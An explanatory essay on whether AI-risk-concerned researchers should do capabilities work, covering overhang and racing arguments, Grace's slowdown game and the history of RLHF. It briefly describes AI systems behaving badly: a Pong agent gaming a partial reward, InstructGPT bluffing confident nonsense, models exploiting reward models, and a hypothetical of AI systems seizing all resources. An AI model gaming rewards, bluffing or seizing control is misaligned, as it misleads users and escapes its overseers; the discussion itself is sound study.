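# Capabilities work by safety-minded researchers, and harm from misaligned AI without superintelligence

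## The two questions and the terms they use

Capabilities work is research or engineering that lets AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply or reliably. Safety research is research meant to reduce the harm AI systems may do, whatever its side effects. Some people do capabilities work even though they fear its consequences. They often fear an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others who share this fear tell them to stop.

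Their disagreement raises the question of whether a person who worries about harm from AI may make AI more capable, and whether they sometimes should. Individuals face this question when they choose a job, and companies face it when they decide whether to train a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For *Anonymous advice*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours put the job version to 22 people its staff considered well informed, and 11 replied. Expert 3 thinks the main effect of capabilities work is to hasten the destruction of everything. Expert 10 also dislikes faster progress, all else equal, but thinks that one engineer usually adds little to it and that the good they can do inside a company easily outweighs the harm. Eleven hand-picked people are not a representative sample of the field, but these two give opposite advice despite having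 much the same fear.

A separate question is whether an efficient system with the wrong objective must be superintelligent to cause harm, meaning far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. In the familiar worry, as Sohl-Dickstein (2023) describes it, people build a superintelligent AI whose objectives do not quite match human values, and if the system is powerful and inflexible enough, even a subtle mismatch could be an existential risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out the same worry as a chain of premises, in which the dangerous systems are also "superhuman" and able to take control of the future from people. Someone who thinks such systems are impossible might conclude that they need not worry about misalignment.

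DialecticEel (2022), in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes that conclusion. Companies run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and keep the version that scores better, and the score is usually clicks or profit rather than anyone's wellbeing. The statistics are simple. DialecticEel approximates the size of a company's total effect on a person as

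|ΔH| ≈ ⟨∂H/∂C⟩ × T

where ΔH is the change in the person, ⟨∂H/∂C⟩ is the average strength of the company's influence on them at any moment, and T is how long they are exposed. The intelligence of the system is not a term in the formula. It can raise the strength of the influence, as DialecticEel grants, but potent content or long exposure can produce a large effect without it. A commenter called Dagon objected that this hides the hard part, since finding content that grips people takes a complex search, perhaps a fresh one for each person. DialecticEel answered that people do the searching, because the platform rewards them for it. That answer leaves plenty of intelligence in the process, but most of it is human, and the program that picks the winner can stay crude. The formula has no measurements behind it, so it can say where to look for harm but not how much there is.

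Whether misaligned AI can cause harm without superintelligence matters when choosing what to work on. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can disregard misalignment only if its harms depend on superintelligence. Otherwise, they still have to consider the harm that more capable, cheaper or more widely used systems could do with the wrong objective.

### Capabilities work and safety research

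Making large models more efficient to train is a clear case of capabilities work. An engineer might improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, or get the same result with less precise arithmetic, which takes less computation. Developers can then train a stronger model on the same budget. In the replies that 80,000 Hours collected, Expert 6 names this as the largest category of work likely to bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

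Work at the other end takes an ability away. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss removing dangerous capabilities from a model, which researchers call unlearning. A model that has lost the information needed to attack a power station cannot help an attacker, however cleverly the attacker asks. Shah and colleagues add that unlearning has so far been hard to achieve and may damage useful abilities. It is still clearly safety research, because the model can do less if it succeeds.

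Teaching a language model to do what its users ask is both safety work and capabilities work. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Expert 6 observes that aligning a language model counts as capabilities work because it makes the model more useful. But it doesn't give the underlying model a much better understanding of the world, which Expert 6 regards as a key driver of the danger. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that occurs as a side effect of safety research.

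Better capabilities can also make a system safer. Shah and colleagues list them among four remedies for what they call mistakes, which are harms that a system causes without knowing it. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A more capable agent might have noticed. Safety research can also backfire. Expert 8 warns that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of later trouble or encourages a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

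Expert 8 concludes that the line between safety and capabilities is too fuzzy to guide most individual decisions, though large funders and laboratories should pay attention to it. Expert 9 agrees that much promising safety research also advances capabilities, but thinks capabilities research rarely advances safety, and then only by accident. Expert 9 has the stronger argument on this point, because some cases are clear even if the line is fuzzy. For example, a faster optimiser is capabilities work however one classifies RLHF.

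The debate over the effects of such work uses three more terms. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. Expert 6 has replaceability in mind when discounting projects that closely resemble what others are doing anyway. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power or money not yet spent on training, that could make later progress sudden. Capability restraint means slowing or halting frontier AI development, whether by agreement, by law or by a developer's own decision.

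### Generality, efficiency and fit

People tend to call a system "advanced" or "intelligent" without saying which of three properties they mean. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Efficiency here is how far the system gets towards its objective with a given amount of time, data or money. Fit is how closely that objective matches what people want from the system.

A navigation app is a narrow system: it plans routes but cannot write a letter or read an X-ray. It is also very efficient, comparing more routes in a second than a driver could in a day. A chatbot is far more general but may well give a worse route. The app minimises travel time, which is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. How well this proxy fits depends on the person. It is close to perfect for a driver late for work, but poor for families on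 a quiet street that the app uses to save drivers two minutes, and a better route-finder would send more cars past their homes.

Several research frameworks make part of this separation. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), distinguishes performance, which is how capable a system is at a task, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It grades efficacy by combining how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. On this scale, near-total control of a simulated world gets the same grade as slight control of the physical one. A mediocre optimiser in a hospital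 may therefore deserve as much attention as a brilliant one in a game, such as AlphaGo, one of the paper's examples, which plays the board game Go better than any human. None of the four dimensions measures whether an agent's goal is good, so fit has to be considered separately.

Generality is uneven as well. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten areas of cognition with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scores combine strong results on knowledge with a severe weakness in long-term memory.

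A bad result alone does not show which property caused it. Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that a system that seems stupid is often doing well at what its training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong thing. The cause matters when weighing capabilities work, because a more capable version should fail less only if the original failed because it was weak. If a hospital's software fails because it predicts what patients will cost when the doctors need to know who is ill, a more capable version will predict cost more accurately and may leave the sick no better off.

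### Misalignment, misuse and accident

A misaligned system effectively pursues an objective different from what its designers intended, or different from what is good for the people it affects. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. The navigation app does what its designers intended but harms people on the quiet street. A supermarket loyalty program that gives far too many discounts benefits customers but doesn't do what its designers intended.

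Writers on safety often judge misalignment only against the designer's intention. Shah and colleagues define it as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, with "knowingly" read broadly enough to include a bias the model absorbed in training. By that definition, a product that maximises clicks because its maker wants clicks is not misaligned even if it harms its users, though it may be badly misaligned by the standard of the users' interests. Much of the disagreement over whether present-day systems are "really" misaligned comes from people applying different standards to the same product.

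Misalignment is usually discussed alongside misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as people using AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malice, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Reducing misalignment does not necessarily reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that serves its user's goals can also serve a user with harmful goals.

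Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that the categories of misuse and accident leave out many causes of harm. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural because they lie in the incentives around a technology, so replacing one careless person might have changed little. Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster because its rivals do, are also structural.

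Even the word "accident" is disputed. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one side argues that harm from negligence shouldn't be called an accident, because doing so excuses the people who were negligent. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, goes further and doubts that the categories can sort the cases at all. She defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its creators did not, and an accident as one that those in power did not want and that came about through error. She then imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his firm thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that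 if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. The systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to keep a set of twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

All three labels fit. The strange final goal belonged to the AI systems, so this was misalignment. Bob knowingly preferred his own business to everyone else's future, so it was also misuse. The lawmakers and engineers who left the decision to Bob may have blundered, which makes it an accident too. Grace concludes that outcomes result from the combined choices of several parties, and that it makes little sense to trace them to one party's values.

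Her example depends on Bob's foresight. Most people who buy software have no view about the next few centuries, and if Bob had none either, there would be little reason to call the case misuse. The other two labels would still overlap, and Shah and colleagues likewise warn that their categories are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The terms are more useful as questions about a case than as categories for it: whose intention did the outcome defeat, whose interests did it damage, and who could have foreseen it?

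### General models in late 2026

As of late November 2026, frontier models do long stretches of skilled work but remain weak at judgement. The nonprofit METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in human working time, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But when models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google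 that models manage much shorter tasks in real, messy work. METR also estimated that the AI company Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did up to October 2025, mostly because its staff use AI to build AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently or not at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of 2027, which comes with no definition, with an expert panel's median of 2050 for a system that outdoes top professionals at 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects human-level cognition in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's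 *'It's Soon'* (2026). In December 2025 he was still predicting five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) summarises an October survey of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% held that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most had predicted too little progress, while only the heads of AI companies had mostly predicted slightly too much.

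## Does building capabilities sooner give safety research more time?

Kaj Sotala (2022), in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, argues that working on capabilities now could lengthen the period in which alignment research can be effective, even though it speeds up AI. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue the objective its designers intend. It requires some understanding of how AGI works, which nobody has, and Sotala expects capabilities research to supply it. He also expects capabilities research to go more slowly now than it would after a delay, because by then people would have more computing power and would know more about the brain. Progress after a delay might be too fast for anyone to turn new knowledge about AI into knowledge about alignment.

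Sotala came to this view after studying how quickly an AI might become superintelligent and what disasters might follow. Everything he wrote rested on assumptions about what AGI would look like, and one wrong assumption could make a whole paper meaningless. He eventually left the field because he thought it was too early to do useful work in it.

Sotala's other evidence comes from language models. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, was studying them because its staff thought the work resembled problems that later systems would pose. That work was impossible until deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had produced language models. If deep learning had started later and developers had then rushed through it, Redwood would have had fewer years to work. Sotala also cites InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which gave confident nonsense when people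 asked about things it had no information on. Several people compared it to a student bluffing through an exam. Anyone selling a question-answering system wants to stop this, so capabilities researchers have their own reason to study something like deception while the stakes are still low.

Sotala's last example is more speculative. People reward a model for answers that look right, and with enough training pressure, some answers will look right without being right. Humans, however, can sincerely want to help each other. Sotala thinks this requires a theory of mind, a grasp of what another person wants, and that alignment researchers must wait until someone can build one. A commenter replied that the same reasoning would imply that people only pretend to be friendly, because they reward each other for seeming friendly, yet some of them really are. If the commenter is right, honest models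 may not need any new capability.

The Redwood and InstructGPT examples are good evidence that some safety research can't be done until the systems it studies exist. But they don't show that building those systems sooner leaves more time to study them.

### Whether early progress makes later progress slower

One commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that building capabilities sooner gives safety research more time only if it makes the arrival of AGI more gradual. Otherwise, speeding up is like putting every alignment researcher to sleep for some years, which loses the research they could have done in that time.

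The commenter doubted that a delay would make later progress faster. That happens only if something useful to AI builds up in the meantime, and Sotala had suggested computing power and neuroscience. The commenter thought the world already had enough hardware for AGI and lacked only the algorithms. Neuroscience that helps people invent those algorithms is itself capabilities research, so delaying capabilities research delays it too. Smaller obstacles, such as immature programming tools, might take a few months to overcome today and a few weeks in a decade, a difference too small to matter much.

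Capabilities work may also not produce the understanding Sotala wants from it. Another commenter compared today's experiments to testing a new engine design and noting only whether it runs better or worse than expected. Engineers would learn far more by opening the engine and measuring its temperatures, pressures and friction, the commenter argued, but most capabilities researchers do not attempt the equivalent. Sotala agreed, but replied that an engine has to be built before anyone can put sensors in it. For example, researchers could not have analysed the inner workings of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, before it existed. He expected researchers to turn to theory once tinkering stopped producing easy results.

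His answer works better for new kinds of systems, which give safety researchers something they could never study before, than for somewhat larger versions of familiar ones, which may add little. A third commenter made a similar point in reply to Sotala, saying that the case for more capabilities might have been stronger earlier, but that researchers could already do a lot with the powerful language models available, without any further advance.

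### Ten years or six

One participant in the discussion made up two schedules to show what is at stake. In the first, safety researchers have ten years but see the decisive kind of system, the kind that will become AGI, only in the last two. In the second, they have six years and can study that kind of system throughout. Suppose a year of safety research without such systems yields *a* units of progress and a year with them yields *b*. The long schedule yields 8*a* + 2*b* and the short one 6*b*, so the short one wins when

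6*b* > 8*a* + 2*b*, which means *b* > 2*a*.

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the short schedule is ahead, 18 to 14. Lowering *b* to 1.5 puts the long schedule ahead, 11 to 9.

The threshold of 2 is the eight years lost without the systems divided by the four years gained with them. If hurrying gained only one extra year with the systems, so that the short schedule lasted three years, *b* would have to be more than eight times *a*. If it gained none, as in the sleeping-researchers objection, no value of *b* would be enough.

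Nobody has measured *b*/*a*, but one could list the safety methods that developers use on current models and count how many came from research done before language models existed. If very few did, *a* is small. Sotala's experience with strategy research suggests that it is, though he is only one researcher. One could also check how often a finding about a small model still holds for a much larger one. If it usually does, researchers can learn a lot without waiting for larger models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that it is often hard to establish whether such findings hold. It also says that capable systems might do alignment research themselves as well as being objects of study, which is a reason to expect a large *b*.

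Some useful work, though, needs no advanced system. A commenter who valued longer timelines pointed out that efforts to build up the safety field had only recently begun in earnest, and that recruits need time to train and then to have a career. The sum above leaves out how such gains carry over to later years. If the first eight years doubled what each later year could yield, the long schedule would produce 8*a* + 4*b*, and the short one would produce more only if *b* were more than four times *a*.

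The sum also assumes that researchers either have full access to the decisive systems or have none. If language models are already the right kind of system, researchers have that access now, and hurrying only removes years with access. Ten more years would then yield 10*b* and six would yield 6*b*, so hurrying yields less whatever the value of *b*. Sotala's argument was therefore more persuasive before language models existed, unless today's models still lack something essential.

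### The overhang argument

Computing power is the most plausible thing to build up during a delay. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this point in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to argue for building AGI sooner. He distinguished how soon AGI arrives from the speed of the "takeoff", the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". One reason was that an early AGI would leave "less of a compute overhang", or less accumulated computing power. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended that work with a similar argument.

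A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* imagines that nobody invests in AI for twenty years while the price of computing halves every two and a half years. After that, computing would cost 1/256 as much, and $7 trillion of hardware would cost about $27 billion. Whoever then worked out how to build AGI could run it on an enormous number of machines at once. At today's prices, they would have to wait for factories to make more chips, and safety researchers could use that time.

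This is a good argument against stopping for a long time and then sprinting, but a much weaker one against working slowly without stopping. One commenter on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* noted that ten years of steady work and ten years of rest followed by a quick build both put AGI ten years away, but are very different situations. The same commenter was puzzled that Altman linked short timelines with a small overhang. If AGI arrived very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up their use of computing power.

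Two thought experiments in the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* show that there is no simple link between an early AGI and a slow takeoff. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, AGI would come twenty years later, but the takeoff would be just as fast. If the next century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would come much sooner and the takeoff would last a day. The effect of speeding up progress depends on which inputs people add. Someone who wants a slow takeoff should avoid adding more of the scarcest input, which people who reason as Altman did usually think is chips.

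OpenAI later sought more of that input. In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that the plan contradicted his essay, since cheaper computing speeds up AI without necessarily adding to anyone's understanding of it. The post predicted that he would not raise the full sum, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment. In a later comment, the author put the computing deals that OpenAI secured in 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion. That figure is an upper limit on commitments, not money already spent, but a company trying to keep chips scarce would not have sought such deals.

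One commenter, who works on AI chips, argued in defence that chips that go straight into working AI clusters don't sit idle, and that developers can learn from each expansion before the next. The commenter added that manufacturers design these chips for current kinds of neural network, so a very different and more dangerous system might not run on them. A critic replied that a larger stock of chips would still give any future breakthrough more computing power. Even if the defence is right, it undermines the case for hurrying, because if developers use chips as fast as factories make them, slower but steady development need not leave a pile of unused chips either. And if a shortage of chips would keep a takeoff slow, OpenAI is helping to end that shortage.

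The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the chip plan invalidated the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy. That seems a fair judgement of the company, but the overhang argument could still be right, and someone who was not also buying chips could make it consistently.

Altman's other reason for short timelines was that they seemed "more amenable to coordination". A commenter on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* was willing to entertain this but thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while greatly intensifying race dynamics. Altman wrote in the same essay that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical junctures.

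### The case for slowing down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects that people who fear AI have been too quick to dismiss slowing it now. She counts many things as slowing, from reducing funding to halting one category of work until researchers can be confident it is safe. She points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries barely pursue human cloning, even without an explicit agreement among them. These cases show that restraint is possible, but Grace was writing three weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most of the money now behind AI had arrived.

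Even a short delay could help a lot, in her view. A one-year delay gives eight billion people another year each, and only a tiny part of that time has to go to something useful for the delay to help. Relations between countries may improve, and the public may change its mind quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. These are reasons to think *a* is larger than Sotala supposed, since diplomacy and public opinion can change before a more advanced model exists.

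A familiar objection is that a cautious developer only hands the lead to a reckless one. Grace answers with a simple game between two players who each have ten units of value at stake and can pay one unit to build AI. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If the world survives and only one has built, the builder takes the other's ten units. The average results for the first player are:

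| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to start building if each expects the other to hold back. With these payoffs, building is always better when the risk of destruction is below 45%, and never better when it is above 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented and that the loss from real extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of research. A larger loss would make holding back attractive at lower levels of risk. In this game, a rival's existence isn't enough to justify racing, though that doesn't settle what anyone should do about AI.

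Grace also takes the case for speed seriously. Building each capability as soon as it is possible may make progress smoother, leaving fewer chances for one group to get far ahead. If the money available for hardware grows regardless of how fast AI advances, a push now may force slower progress later. She also considers a "slowing budget", the limited time a developer with a small lead can delay before losing it. The developer might do best to save that delay until systems are advanced enough for safety researchers to learn the most from them. Grace thinks each of these arguments could go either way.

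The slowing budget fits Sotala's argument well, because a developer could build informative systems quickly and then spend longer studying them. But the developer has to be able to slow down at that point. Some developers may want to, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested when he called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Slowing down is much harder while rivals carry on.

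### When the whole race speeds up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, which they define as making AI decisions mainly to reach AGI before others do. Their main target is the idea that a country should race for its own advantage, but they also argue that racing makes safety research harder. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the highest level it has reached. Researchers test models and make forecasts to see whether the frontier is about to pass the safety range. When it is, the developer needs capability restraint, and a warning is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. They may overstate this a little, since a warning can also show engineers what to fix, though fixing it takes time, which is scarce in a race.

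Their second argument is that racing gives safety researchers less time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the pace of AI development at every point, researchers have half as long to study each generation or use it in their work. Suppose a generation would have lasted two years and safety research makes *r* units of progress a year. The total for that generation then falls from 2*r* to *r*, and the loss repeats at every level of capability. Safety research would have to go twice as fast to make up for it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw both people and AI systems away from safety and towards capabilities.

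A doubling is plausible, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already sped up by about that much. Safety researchers at Anthropic need a similar speed-up to make as much progress per model generation as before. AI may be speeding up safety research as well, so the estimate doesn't show that safety progress per generation has halved.

Sotala thinks alignment research needs advanced systems to study, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are willing to grant that it may depend mostly on progress at the frontier. They disagree about how a push now affects the years that follow. In Sotala's favourable case, the decisive systems arrive early and researchers then get six years with them instead of two. But if the whole ten-year schedule runs at double speed, eight years without the systems become four, and two years with them become one. If safety research makes *a* units of progress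 per year without the systems and *b* with them, total progress halves from 8*a* + 2*b* to 4*a* + *b*, however large *b* is.

Advancing capabilities now could slow later work by using up chips or money that developers would otherwise have saved for a later period of rapid development. It could also attract investors and rivals, who would speed up every later stage. OpenAI's computing deals and the rush of competition after ChatGPT look much more like the second effect. Anyone relying on Sotala's argument today therefore has to explain why their contribution would bring useful systems forward without shortening the time until the systems that follow them.

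Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise risks that Sotala's argument about alignment does not cover. Keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it and reaching an agreement between the United States and China both depend partly on institutions. Passing a law takes time, especially in a democracy, and faster progress in machine learning does little to speed up public deliberation.

A commenter on Sotala's post thought that a rush might nevertheless lead to a slowdown later. If developers had plainly neglected safety, decision-makers might become alarmed when AGI was close and regulate it, stretching the last stage from two years to eight, whereas they might let development continue if safety looked well funded. The commenter invented these numbers, but a fourfold gain in the most useful years would make up for much of the time lost to earlier haste. The slowdown would also require governments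 to restrain their own companies when they most feared losing to another country's.

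## Human-feedback training and the success of ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind began developing RLHF in 2017, partly because they worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and rival companies and investors rushed into AI. Some people who fear AI therefore regard RLHF as safety research that did more for capabilities than for safety. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, thinks it was worth doing.

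### How the method works

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, because questions in the training text often come in lists.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI later adapted for ChatGPT. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes several answers to each of many more prompts, and people rank them. The developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts how much people will like it. Finally, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers,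 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage, so the developers can use far more of them than they could pay people to judge.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

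*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to short video clips and compared it to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and answer B claims that the sky reflects the sea. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The predicted probability that a person prefers A depends only on the gap between the scores, which is 1, so it is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, which is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if they pick A and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if they pick B. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the error, and the less likely choice produces a stronger adjustment. The gradient that widens the gap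 if they pick A has size 0.27, while the one that narrows it if they pick B has size 0.73.

The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a main model that chases its scores too hard will find answers that score well but that people would reject. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

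r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave the answer before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1 and an answer that scores 2.0 but has become 100 times as likely as it was. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46, which leaves 1.54. An answer that scores 1.8 and has only become twice as likely loses 0.07 and keeps 1.73, so it comes out ahead despite its lower score.

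### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, which did not involve language, began from the difficulty of specifying what people want. Nobody knows how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may satisfy the formula without making edible eggs. They linked this difficulty to wider fears about misalignment and thought that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing those fears. They also hoped to make reinforcement learning useful for more tasks, so the work had a capabilities motive from the start.

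The researchers trained simulated robots on eight tasks and software agents on seven Atari games, without showing them the real score. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. With 5,500 comparisons, the Atari agents matched or beat agents trained on the real score in some games, but in Q*bert they never got past the first level. The method also worked for tasks that had no score. The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips in less than an hour.

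Collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training led to a small case of misalignment, because the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. This was affordable, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

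Christiano wanted to move to language models quickly, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a team at OpenAI, which finished a first version of human-feedback training for language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, when colleagues were already turning the method into a product.

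That product was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the written demonstrations, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt. In tests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only a given text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

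The improvement in safety was uneven. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and it was more toxic when asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when they could lead to harm.

The method also took little computing. The final training of the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for one day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI would get more from aligning existing models than from training larger ones, at least for its customers' tasks. They presented this as good news for safety, because developers are unlikely to adopt an expensive safety method. But the method also has a large capabilities externality, since it improved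 the product more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods but slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT was free to use, and MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million users in January, two months after its release.

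### Christiano's defence

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they judge best. He always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people may not be able to tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well until it can do irreversible damage faster than anyone can react.

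Christiano had ideas for dealing with these problems, such as having AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He developed RLHF partly to overcome that objection.

Christiano mainly argues that basic solutions have to exist before anyone can work productively on harder problems. If nobody has built RLHF, few people can be persuaded to study a speculative failure of it, especially while models still have many ordinary failures. Once RLHF exists, researchers can look for the failure instead of arguing about it. More ambitious proposals also need the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other and a person judges, so a model still has to learn from costly human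 judgments. Building these systems teaches engineers what is practical. Christiano contrasts this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who often dismisses plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thinks some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters.

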